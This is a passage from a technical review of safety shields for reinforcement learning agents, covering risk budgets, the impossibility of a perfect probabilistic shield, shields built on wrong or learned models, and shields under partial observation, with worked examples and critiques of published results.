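At the speed measured for the cart-pole, the check would take nearly eight hours at the 100th step and more than six weeks at the 1,000th. If each check were limited to one second, the shield would soon reject every proposed action and leave the backup in control permanently.

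A faster computer would not entirely solve this. Suppose every useful action carries a true risk of at least one in a million. From the 175th step on, the permitted risk is lower than that, so even a shield that calculated every risk exactly would block every useful action.

The formula also allocates 61 percent of the risk budget to the first step and 94 percent to the first ten. Dividing the budget evenly makes more sense for a mission of known length, but is impossible for a run that never ends. For a mission of 10,000 steps and a total risk of 5 percent, each step may carry a risk of 1 in 200,000, which takes about 2.4 million simulated runs to verify.

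Bastani and colleagues expect practical programs to use constant values, and their own experiments used 59 runs per step. The shielded cart-pole and a simulated bicycle were safe in all 100 random runs of each test. If every step had carried a 5 percent risk, a 200-step run would have survived less than once in 25,000 attempts, so the real risk must have been far below the bound. Some tests added normally distributed noise, which is unbounded and so falls outside the theorem. The shield was also cautious. In about half of the ordinary bicycle runs, the backup took over and the bicycle made no further progress, probably because an obstacle blocked the way.

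### Local risk limits

Computer scientists often model chance with a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which each action leads to possible next states with fixed probabilities. If the number of states is finite and the probabilities are known, a program can compute each state's minimum risk, which is the probability of ever reaching a bad state from that state under the safest policy.

The strictest shield allows no risk. It guards against every outcome with positive probability, so computing it amounts to solving the safety game described earlier, with chance as the opponent. Its guarantee is permanent, but it may block an action because it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident.

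A more lenient shield sets a limit on the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that builds such shields for standard training programs. The software computes an action's risk by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s') · V(s')

The sum is over the possible next states s'. P(s, a, s') is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and V(s') is the smallest possible risk from s'. The shield allows an action if its risk is within the limit. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the least risky ones.

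But the agent does not have to act as safely as possible afterwards, so the limit for each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example that we can picture as a robot facing three patches of ice. The robot has a 10 percent chance of falling on each patch it crosses. It can go round the first two but has to cross the third. The total risk must not exceed 20 percent.

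If the robot crosses the first patch and then acts as safely as possible, its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield with a limit of 0.2 allows the crossing. The same calculation gives 0.19 at the second patch, so the shield allows that crossing too. A robot that crosses all three patches falls with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent.

The total risk is much higher with more patches. If a robot can choose to cross twenty patches, each with a 4 percent risk, a shield with a limit of 5 percent may allow every crossing, and the robot falls in 56 percent of runs. To limit the total, the shield must track the risk the robot has already taken. In the first example, it may let the robot cross the second patch only if it went round the first.

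Local limits can still make an agent much safer. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 percent chance of slipping north or south. With shield limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent fell only a few times during training, while an unshielded agent kept falling throughout. In another test, the agent had to avoid an opponent that patrolled a fixed route. With a shield that had a limit of zero and assumed worst-case behavior from the opponent, the agent learned to avoid capture persistently. A local limit of zero also limits the risk over the whole run to zero, because no action adds any risk.

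### Why no shield can do both jobs

A perfect shield would keep the total risk within the limit and would never interfere with a policy that already does so. Heck and colleagues prove that such a shield does not always exist. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP that has none.

Take a limit of 50 percent, and suppose chance sends an agent to room A or room B with equal probability. In each room, the agent can choose a harmless action or a fatal one. There are three policies to consider:

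- A policy that chooses the fatal action only in room A fails half the time, which is within the limit.
- A policy that chooses it only in room B also fails half the time.
- A policy that chooses it in both rooms always fails.

Suppose the agent is in room A and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the first policy, which was acceptable. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action in room B, because otherwise the third policy would always fail. But blocking it there interferes with the second policy, which was also acceptable.

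The shield cannot distinguish these policies because it observes what the agent does in only one room. A program that could examine the whole policy could distinguish them. The problem also disappears when the limit is zero, as in "never hit anything". Each run can then be checked on its own, because a single fatal action breaks the rule whatever the agent would have done elsewhere. A limit such as "hit something in at most half of all runs" depends on all possible runs together, and a shield observes only one of them.

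### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path that chance did not take. It adds up the extra risk from each of the agent's choices, weighted by the probability of the run up to that choice. It allows further risks as long as the total does not exceed the limit minus the smallest possible risk from the start.

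This shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it does not enforce the limit. In room A, the fatal action's extra risk of 1 is weighted by one half, so the total is exactly 0.5 and the shield allows the action. The same happens in room B, so the shield does not change the policy that always fails.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It allows extra risk only after the agent's observed choices have been safe enough to offset that assumed danger. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it blocks the fatal action in both rooms and so interferes with both acceptable policies.

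A saturated shield stays within the limit but would break it if it allowed any further policy. For the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in A, and another allows it only in B. A third allows it in both rooms, with probability up to 30 percent in A and 70 percent in B. None of these is better than the others in general, so the designer has to choose which acceptable policies to give up.

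Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. Their program instead approaches one step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the actions the agent proposed in particular situations, where a situation includes the whole history of the run. For each proposal, it computes the highest risk that any policy could have if the shield also allowed that proposal. If this risk is within the limit, the program adds the proposal to the shield. The order matters because an early addition can raise the risk enough that adding a more useful proposal later would exceed the limit.

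The program can also learn while the agent is working, but it must update the shield only between runs. If it updated the shield during a run that went to room A, it would calculate that allowing the fatal action there keeps the risk at 50 percent, and would allow it. In a run that went to room B, it would allow the fatal action there for the same reason. The agent would then die in every run, even though each update looks safe on its own.

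The limit applies to each run separately. If a drone makes 1,000 deliveries with a limit of 5 percent per delivery, the shield permits up to 50 crashes on average.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone delivery tasks, the larger with 87,000 states. One agent was greedy and ignored safety, one was timid and one acted at random. The table shows results for the greedy agent with a limit of 20 percent. The local shield limits how much each action may add to the risk, and the constructed shield is built from a log of a million steps.

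| Task | Failures, no shield | Choices allowed, zero-risk shield | Failures, local shield | Choices allowed, local shield | Failures, constructed shield | Choices allowed, constructed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% | 73.5% | 12.5% | 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% | about 100% | 9.7% | 90.8% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% | about 100% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
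| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 91.5% | 20.0% | 74.3% |

In the corridor, the zero-risk shield blocked almost everything the greedy agent proposed, even though the agent was within the limit from the start. The local shield did almost nothing on two tasks and exceeded the limit on both. On the larger drone task, it had fewer failures and blocked fewer choices than the constructed shield, but its design did not guarantee this.

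The pessimistic shield was almost identical to the zero-risk shield in these tests. The optimistic shield barely helped the random agent in the corridor, which failed about 73 percent of the time with or without it, even with a 5 percent limit. The weighting explains this. After ten random choices among four actions, any particular run has a probability below one in a million, so even a certain fall adds almost nothing to the total.

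Some of the published figures for the optimistic shield are hard to compare with the rest. On the power-management task, the greedy agent failed 47.9 percent of the time without a shield but only 16.5 percent of the time with the optimistic shield, even though that shield allowed practically all the agent's choices. The difference is probably because Heck and colleagues simulated the optimistic shield over runs of 50 steps but calculated most of the other figures exactly, with no 50-step limit.

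The constructed shields need data from the situations where they will be used. In most cases, 40,000 steps of log data brought the shield close to its final permissiveness. For the random agent on the smaller drone task, even a million steps gave no improvement over the zero-risk shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats the same history. Shields that ignore history generalise faster and sometimes did better, but on many tasks they blocked far more actions.

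### An agent that declares its risks

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the two-room problem by requiring more information from the agent. The state includes an extra number, the safety level, which is the highest probability of failure the agent may still incur. This level starts at the overall limit p. With each action, the agent must also declare a new safety level for every possible next state.

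These declarations must satisfy two conditions. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level. No state may have a level below its smallest possible risk, so a bad state always has a level of 1.

The total risk stays within p because the average level over all possible runs starts at p and never rises. Every failed run has a level of 1, so if more than a fraction p of runs had failed, the average would be above p. This bound holds after any number of steps, and so for a run of unlimited length.

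In the two-room example, the agent has to declare its levels before it knows which room it will enter. It can choose 1 for room A and 0 for room B, or the reverse, but not 1 for both. The shield therefore allows either acceptable policy but not the one that always fails. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because their shields observe only the agent's choices on the path it takes. The disadvantage is that the policy must be trained to declare levels, so this shield does not work with a finished policy that does not declare them.

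On the ice, the robot starts with a level of 0.2. If it crosses the first patch, the 10 percent chance of a fall uses up 0.1. The remaining 0.1 is spread over the 90 percent of cases in which the robot stays upright, so its new level is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Crossing the second patch would need a level of 0.19, so the robot can cross it only about one time in eight, chosen at random, and must otherwise go round it. If the robot goes round the first patch, it keeps its level of 0.2 and may always cross the second.

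A risk budget that depends on the agent's plans wastes less than one that shrinks over time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the program has the exact values of the smallest possible risks, the best policy under their shield is also the best of all policies that keep the total risk within p. With close approximations, the best policy under the shield is nearly as good, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p.

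They tested the method on a streaming problem, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with limits from 0.1 to 5 percent. The shielded agents stayed within their limits both during and after training. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly when the direct route ran too close to lava. Agents trained with two constrained learning methods also learned to respect the limits, but neither method earned a good reward on every task.

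The method can start only if the smallest possible risk from the initial state is at most p. If every state carries some minimum risk at every step, the probability of eventually failing is 1 under any policy, so no limit below 1 is achievable. A drone in wind of unlimited strength can have a permanent guarantee of this kind only if it can land somewhere the wind cannot harm it.

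## When the environment model is wrong

A car is travelling at 20 m/s, just over 50 metres from the wall. Its shield assumes that full braking slows it by 5 m/s², but the road is wet and full braking slows it by only 4 m/s². The learned policy proposes holding the speed for another half-second step. In the shield's simulation, the car then has just over 40 metres left and needs 40 metres to stop, so the shield accepts the action. The real car needs 50 metres, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s even though the shield brakes fully from then on.

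The safety proof is correct, but it applies to a car with better brakes than this one. Heck and colleagues likewise write that a shield enforces safety "within the assumed model". In the previous section, braking also varied, but the shield had the correct limits on that variation and could check the worst case. Here it has only a single, incorrect braking figure.

The error is discovered too late, because the strength of a car's brakes can be observed only while the car is braking. After half a second of full braking, the car is travelling at 18 m/s instead of the predicted 17.5, with 30.5 metres left. Even the assumed brakes would need 32.4 metres to stop from there, so a simulation from the current state, the extra test suggested earlier, would fail and show that some premise is false. By then the crash is already certain, because the real brakes need 40.5 metres.

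### The missing margin

If the brakes are really b' and the model has b, the car needs an extra distance of

v²/2 × (1/b' − 1/b)

With b' = 4 and b = 5, this is v²/40, or 2.5 metres at 10 m/s, 10 metres at 20 m/s and 22.5 metres at 30 m/s. A fixed buffer of 10 metres would have prevented the crash but would be too short at any higher speed. Putting 4 m/s² into the model is simpler and gives the same 60-metre limit as the worst-case check in the previous section.

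Someone still has to know that the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s². Underestimating the braking can also be unsafe. At the level crossing described earlier, gatekeeper accepted a plan in which the car braked over 40 metres and stopped 5 metres past the tracks. If the real brakes manage 6 m/s², the car stops after 33 metres, on the crossing. A shield that relies on plans like this needs both a lower and an upper limit on the braking.

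### What the model has to cover

Let F(x, u) be the set of next states that the model allows after action u in state x. If the real next state is always in F(x, u), and the shield checks every state in F(x, u), the worst-case induction from the previous section applies to the real machine. The model can be crude, and it can leave out anything that has no effect on safety. F(x, u) only has to contain the real next state for states and actions that can occur under the shield.

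A wrong parameter is the mildest violation of this condition, because the model still has the right variables and a margin can cover the error. A missing object is worse, because a margin on the parameters can't make up for it. If the model contains no cyclist, the simulated car drives through the place where the cyclist is, even if the model allows for weak brakes.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, describes a hypothetical failure. A robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind another object, and its internal state loses the obstacle's location. The model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop. The survey also notes that some models learn only what helps to predict reward. Such a model can fail to distinguish two situations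 that differ in a detail that determines which action is safe.

Searching for a good plan makes model errors more dangerous, because the search favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. This probably makes a predictive safety filter, which searches many plans for one that passes, more vulnerable to a bad model than a shield that tests a single plan.

One remedy for wrong assumptions about how the environment behaves is to watch for violations. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that existing shields treat their environment model as fixed and correct. It builds its shield from a logical specification that lists the assumptions explicitly. A program detects when events contradict an assumption and repairs the specification while the system runs. The program can detect a failure only after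 it happens, so this method helps more with later violations than with the first.

The third kind of error comes from approximations in the proof itself, such as Bastani's polynomial approximation of the cart-pole's equations. Within the pole's limit of 0.15 radians, a degree-5 polynomial gives the sine to within one part in a billion and the cosine to within two parts in a hundred million. The robust terminal set from the previous section could tolerate far larger errors. If the controller reduces the distance to equilibrium by a fifth at each step, an error of one ten-millionth per step only requires the set to have a radius of at least five ten-millionths. The proof still lacks an error bound for the full equations, which someone could calculate.

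Coarse grids are harder to repair when the program tests only a sample of the states in each cell. If one state in a thousand leads into danger and the program tests 100 at random, it will miss the danger about 90 percent of the time.

### Measuring the brakes

If the unknown is a number such as braking strength, the machine can measure it while it works. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this for a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The controller commands an acceleration u, and the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on slowing by at least

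θ_low × B − φ_high

where θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high an upper bound on φ. The shield uses this rate to calculate the stopping distance.

An expert proves the shield safe once, in a theorem prover, with the bounds left as symbols. The proof covers every pair of valid bounds, so the program can substitute tighter ones at runtime without a new proof. The expert must also show that tighter bounds can only enlarge the set of certified states. Otherwise, a state certified as safe could lose its certification when the bounds are updated.

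For the car, B is 5 m/s², θ is 0.8 and φ is zero. Suppose the designer initially knows only that θ is at least 0.6. The shield then assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s² and requires 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The car measures its deceleration whenever it brakes fully. Each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m/s². The average of n measurements has a one-in-a-million chance of being too high by more than zσ/√n, where z is 4.75. The table assumes that the average is exactly 4 m/s².

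| Measurements | Allowance for error (m/s²) | Braking the shield can count on (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 1.62 | 123 m |
| 10 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 62 m |
| 100 | 0.24 | 3.76 | 53 m |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3.98 | 50 m |

A single measurement gives a worse bound than the initial one, so the program ignores it. After 100 measurements, the shield is within 3 metres of the true stopping distance.

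Each new bound has a small chance of being false, and the program subtracts that chance from a total safety budget of, for example, one in a million. When the budget runs out, the program stops updating the bounds and the machine keeps running. The risk budgets in the previous section had to cover a new gust at every step forever, but here the unknown is a constant, so if a bound is true, it stays true and uses no more of the budget. Feng and colleagues can therefore prove that, with a budget of ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long it lasts.

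A learned program may choose which measurements to combine and how to weight them, but it must do so without seeing their values. If it could keep only the best of the 100 braking measurements, that measurement would typically be about 5.25 m/s², and the car would have the same problem as at the start of this section. For the same reason, the shield never uses a measurement in more than one control cycle.

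The theorem applies only to what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment. The equations must have the assumed form, the measurement errors must follow the stated distribution, and the starting state must be safe under the initial bounds. Brakes that fade as they heat up would violate the first condition, because θ would no longer be constant.

Feng and colleagues' method can handle some quantities that vary. In another version of the train example, the slope of the track is unknown and varies along the way. The expert supplies a limit k on how fast the slope's effect can change per metre, because otherwise a measurement at one point couldn't be used at the next. A measurement taken d metres away then needs an extra allowance of kd. For example, if k is 0.01 m/s² per metre, a measurement from 50 metres back needs an extra allowance of 0.5 m/s².

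### Learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes

Sometimes the form of the equations is unknown. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* learns the dynamics from recorded steps. A Gaussian process fits a smooth function to data and gives a prediction with an uncertainty at each point. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from it. The method uses one Gaussian process per state variable to predict how much that variable will change in one step.

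The system has disturbances within known limits, and its sensors add normally distributed noise of known variance. A state is ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the learned policy's next action followed by the backup policy keeps the system safe and takes it to the terminal set within N steps. Unlike the definition used so far, this one includes the learned policy's action, so whether a state is recoverable may depend on the learned policy.

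To test a state, the shield starts with a normal distribution around the sensor reading and calculates how the distribution moves and spreads over N steps. At each step it draws an ellipsoid around the likely states. It allows the learned policy's action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the terminal set. On the cart-pole with a horizon of 100, this test took 6.5 seconds, while testing 5,000 sampled runs took 116 seconds.

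The guarantee comes in two theorems. By the first, the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − ε if it starts in the terminal set, the backup policy can hold it there, and the permitted risks of the T steps add up to ε. By the second, the ellipsoid test is valid with probability at least 1 − δ under three further conditions:

- The dynamics and the backup policy do not change too abruptly from one state to the next.
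- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, meaning that their errors stay within a fixed multiple of their stated uncertainty.
- The true distributions are close enough to normal that their skewness and other finer features do not matter.

The last condition is another approximation used in a proof. A normal distribution does not stay normal under nonlinear dynamics, so at each step the method replaces the result with a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The paper tests this approximation with 5,000 samples per step. On one obstacle task, 13 of the 21 steps failed the test, including every step from the 12th on, although the paper describes the failures as marginal.

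With so many samples, a test can detect skewness too small to matter for most purposes, but it may matter here because the shield relies on the far tail of the distribution. If all the skewness measured at the last step lay in one direction, a standard correction would raise a tail risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,500. A set of 5,000 samples is too small to settle this, since at a risk of 1 in 10,000 only about 39 percent of such sets would contain even one state that far out.

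The ellipsoids are also too small. The paper calculates their radius from the normal distribution of a single variable, which gives 3.7 standard deviations for a risk of 1 in 10,000. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that radius misses the true state 0.8 percent of the time. The right radius is about 4.85 standard deviations. The chance of crossing any one flat boundary is still no more than 1 in 10,000 at each step. But a recovery has many steps and may pass several boundaries, and the proof includes the risk only once. A larger radius would fix both problems and make the shield more cautious.

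### Gaussian noise and the terminal set

The first theorem assumes that the backup policy keeps the system in the terminal set under every possible sequence of disturbances and sensor errors. This conflicts with normally distributed sensor errors, which, unlike the disturbances, are unbounded. For example, suppose a system with one variable has next state x + u, and the backup sets u to minus half the sensor reading. If the reading is x + v, where v is the sensor error, the next state is 0.5x − 0.5v. The interval from −1 to 1 is invariant as long as v stays between −1 and 1. An error of more than 3 in either direction takes the system out of the interval from anywhere inside it, and with normal noise such an error will eventually happen.

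So the two assumptions can't both hold for a system like the cart-pole, whose backup policy must react to sensor readings to keep the pole up. They can both hold if the backup policy ignores the readings, as when it just keeps the brakes on in a parked car, or if no permitted action could take the system out of the set.

Over a finite run, the repair adds little risk. The designer computes a terminal set that withstands errors of up to six standard deviations, and adds the probability of a larger error to the total risk. That probability is about 2 in a billion per reading, so it adds less than 2 in a million over a run of 200 steps with four readings each.

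The repair fails over an infinite run. According to the paper, its guarantee would extend to infinite runs if the permitted risks shrank over time, but the risk of leaving the terminal set doesn't shrink. A permanent guarantee needs bounded sensor errors. The argument in the paper's appendix that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated relies on such a bound.

### How the Gaussian-process shield performed

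The paper tested its shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shield had a perfect safety record on all ten. Among the methods that were always safe, it had the highest average return on seven tasks, counting two ties. Some of its other leads were well within the margin of error. On one cart-pole task, it had a return of 31, compared with 43 for Bastani's shield and 65 for Banerjee and colleagues' planner, but those two methods had an easier problem, with exact models and no noise.

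Safety violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. The algorithm fills its first data set with random experience, and the theorem does not guarantee safety during this phase.

The paper states a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000 per step, but two of its other figures fit a risk of 1 in 10,000. These are its bound of 98 percent for cart-pole runs that appear to last 200 steps, and the 46,000 samples it says a sampling method would need.

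The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, and the robot collected the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward. The paper attributes this to the quality of the backup policy and the size of the terminal set. The method learns neither, so a designer has to supply both. For Hopper, that meant deriving the backup controller from the simulator's own dynamics near the upright position, so the dynamics were unknown only outside that region.

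### Probabilities learned from samples

For systems with a finite number of states, the model is a list of probabilities that a program can estimate by counting. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the counts to calculate an interval for each probability instead of a single value. Its shield then assumes the worst probabilities within those intervals. As in the earlier method, the agent declares a safety level for each possible next state, but the average of those levels must now stay within the current level under these worst-case probabilities.

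In the ice example, the robot had to cross the third patch and could choose to cross the other two, with a total risk of at most 20 percent. The true risk is 10 percent per patch. The table shows the worst case if a tenth of the samples end in a fall and each patch's interval has 95 percent confidence.

| Samples per patch | Highest plausible risk of one patch | Worst-case risk of crossing only the third | Worst-case risk of crossing one more |
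|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 22.6% |
| 20,000 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 19.8% |

With 10 samples, no shield can meet the limit. With 100, the robot can set off but can only rarely cross an extra patch. With 20,000, it can always cross one, as it could when the shield had the true probabilities.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that follows the shield keeps the real system's total risk within the limit. This guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals. As with the train, the uncertainty is about fixed numbers and does not grow with the length of the run.

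Counting can't prove that something never happens. After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the same kind of interval still allows a risk of 0.37 percent. The designer must therefore supply either a list of the possible next states for each action or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1 percent, the chance of missing a given transition in 1,000 samples is about 1 in 23,000. Neither remedy covers a state that is missing from the model.

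The experiments used two versions each of a streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met their safety limits, and as the number of samples increased, their rewards approached those of a shield that used the true probabilities. A shield that used the estimated probabilities as if they were exact often earned good rewards but frequently missed the limit when there were few samples. The safety measurements were coarse because each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and one failure changes the result by nearly 7 percentage points.

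The samples came from a simulator, and they had to include the most dangerous actions. If the simulator differs from the real system, the intervals apply to the simulator rather than the real system.

### Learning while the shield is on

An agent without a good simulator has to gather its data in the world. If an action looks risky because there is little data about it, the shield blocks it, which prevents the agent from collecting more. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can keep large parts of the environment unexplored, even where every action is safe. Their agent therefore ignores the shield in 5 percent of steps and picks at random from all its actions, including forbidden ones. The rest of the time it follows the shield, which is recomputed from the growing data, usually every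 1,000 episodes.

The adaptive shield gives up any guarantee during training, but it can still greatly reduce the risk. In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, unshielded policies ended up in the well in 99 percent of runs and policies with the adaptive shield in 4 percent. However, in a task where one aircraft must avoid another, the final policies were unsafe in about 8 percent of runs, although the shield's local limit was 5 percent. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early on and its data made that route look safer than unexplored ones, so the cautious shield kept it there. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the figure to 13 percent.

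*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) goes further and learns the backup policy too. The main policy learns to earn reward, and the backup learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. The shield allows an action if the backup could take over afterwards with a risk below that step's limit. The rule can depend on the past. For example, it can require a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The method's guarantees depend on how it estimates the risk.

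- In exact mode, the program has the true transition probabilities and computes the risk and the safest backup in advance. The guarantee holds from the start of training.
- In model-based mode, it estimates the probabilities by counting. The guarantee holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- In model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model. The guarantee holds only when learning has converged, and the theorem gives no time by which that must happen.

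Model-based mode needs on the order of (H/ε)² × S × log(AS/δ) visits to each action in each state, where H is the number of steps the check looks ahead, ε is the permitted error in the risk, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of a misleading estimate. For a small problem with 100 states, four actions, H = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about a billion visits each, ignoring a constant factor, even for actions that lead straight to disaster. If the permitted risk shrinks with the inverse square of time, as an infinite run requires, the number of visits grows with the fourth power of time.

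The model-based and model-free modes also assume that any excessive risk appears within H steps. This assumption replaces the terminal set, and it can easily fail when risk builds up slowly. If an action leads to a state with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster at every step, disaster is eventually certain, but a check against a 5 percent limit must cover 513 steps to detect the excessive risk. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. With a shield lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and failed in 40 percent of runs, but with 100 steps it took the safe road.

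The basic safety theorem also has a gap. It states that the total risk is at most ε if the backup's risk from the start is below ε and the permitted risks of all the steps add up to at most ε. But a run can incur both risks, so the total can approach 2ε. Suppose ε is 10 percent and the first step has an unavoidable risk of 9 percent. The shield hands that step to the backup. If the agent survives, the shield can then allow an action with a risk of 2.4 percent, because the limit for the second step might be 2.5 percent. The total risk is already 11.2 percent. Counting the backup's initial risk toward the ε limit closes the gap.

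In the experiments on finite problems, Goodall and Belardinelli measured safety over the last 100 episodes of training. The learned modes nearly always met their limits, and most of the exceptions were in larger problems. They also compared exact mode with the earlier shield whose agent declares its risks. Exact mode earned more reward on all four tasks, probably because the agent that declares its risks has many more choices to learn. However, only the earlier shield is proven to earn almost as much reward as the best safe policy.

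### What someone must know beforehand

Every one of these methods replaces some knowledge with data, and none of them starts from data alone.

| Method | What it learns | What it needs in advance | When its guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Bounds on unknown quantities | Form of the equations, noise distribution, initial bounds, fallback action | At the first step |
| Gaussian-process shield | The dynamics | Backup policy, terminal set, limits on disturbances, noise variances, smooth dynamics | Once the model is well calibrated |
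| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Transition probabilities | List of states, samples of every action, possible transitions or their minimum probability | After the sampling |
| RECREG, exact mode | Backup policy | Transition probabilities, safe start | At the first step |
| RECREG, model-based mode | Transition probabilities, backup policy | List of states, sufficient look-ahead, safe start | After enough visits |
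| RECREG, model-free mode | Risk of each action, backup policy | List of states, sufficient look-ahead, safe start | When learning has converged |

Only the first method protects a machine from the first step onward without an exact model. Before there is any data, a shield can rely only on its initial bounds, and this method's bounds, though loose, are enough to show that one action is safe.

The car with the wet brakes could use the same approach. If its designer is sure that it can decelerate by at least 3 m/s², it can stop from 10 m/s within 17 metres, so it can safely practise braking on an empty stretch of road. After 100 measurements, the shield can use a guaranteed deceleration of nearly 3.8 m/s² and let the car approach the wall faster, but braking practice provides no information about cyclists.

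## Incomplete observation and late action

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards the wall. Its distance sensor reads 52 metres, but the true gap is 49. This time the shield's braking figure is correct. The shield lets the car hold its speed for another half-second step because it calculates that 42 metres will remain and the car needs 40 to stop. Only 39 metres remain, so the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

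A correct reading that arrives late can do more damage. If the 52 metres were measured half a second ago, the car has since covered another 10 metres. After one more step at full speed it has 32 metres left, and it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

In both cases the proof fails because the simulation did not start from the state the car was in when the action took effect.

### Keeping every possible state

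A shield that cannot know the state can keep a set B of all the states the machine might be in. After an action u and a new observation z, the new set is

B' = {x' : x' can follow some x in B under u, and x' could produce z}

The shield accepts an action only if, for every possible next observation, a single backup policy would take every state in the new set safely to the terminal set. This policy can depend on later observations but not on the true state.

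The induction is then over sets of states. The true state starts in the set and stays there after every update. If the shield accepts an action, some backup works for the whole new set. If the shield refuses, the machine follows the backup that worked for the old set, and the rest of that backup works for whatever set comes next.

A safety margin is enough to handle the car's sensor errors, because full braking is the best rescue from every possible state. If the distance reading may be wrong by up to 3 metres and the speed reading by up to 0.5 m/s, the shield uses the shortest gap and highest speed consistent with the readings. At a reading of 20 m/s, it lets the car hold its speed only if the distance reading is above 55.3 metres, compared with 50 metres for perfect sensors.

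### Two recoverable states and no safe action

A margin is not enough when different states need different rescues. In the earlier example, a car may drive across a 20-metre level crossing but must not stop on it. This time there is also a wall 8 metres beyond the crossing. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its position sensor shows only that the crossing is either 45 or 35 metres ahead.

| Plan | Distance covered | Crossing 45 m ahead | Crossing 35 m ahead |
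|---|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 40 m | stops 5 m short of the crossing | stops on the crossing |
| Hold speed for 1 s, then brake | 60 m | stops on the crossing | stops between crossing and wall |
| Hold speed for 1.5 s, then brake | 70 m | stops between crossing and wall | hits the wall |

Each state has a plan that rescues it, but no single plan rescues both. In the 45-metre case, the car must stop either within 45 metres or after 65 to 73 metres. In the 35-metre case, it must stop after 55 to 63 metres. A shield that checked each state separately would wrongly accept this set of states.

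The answer changes if a roadside marker will show within half a second whether the crossing is the near one or the far one. The car can brake until then. If the crossing is the far one, it keeps braking. If it is the near one, the car holds 17.5 m/s for a second, then brakes again and stops after a total of 57.5 metres, just past the crossing.

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one plan does work for both possibilities. A robot flies towards a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It gets only one reading of its height, from a beacon that always reads 1 too high or always reads 1 too low. The robot remembers the reading and adds each of its later moves to it. If this number is 1.5 when the robot reaches the wall, its true height is either 0.5 or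 2.5, so it passes through one of the doors without ever learning which.

The set also has to be precise. In the example, "somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5" is true, but it includes the stretch of wall between the doors, so the proof fails. Pan and colleagues require the controller's memory to meet three conditions. It must cover every possible starting state, it must represent only safe states, and after every step the updated memory must cover every state the machine could have reached and still meet these requirements. Their program searches for a suitable memory and a strategy together. It solved 29 of 30 test problems with continuous states and actions, in a median time of 15.6 seconds. A proof that no safe strategy exists also counted as a solution.

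### Shields for partial observability

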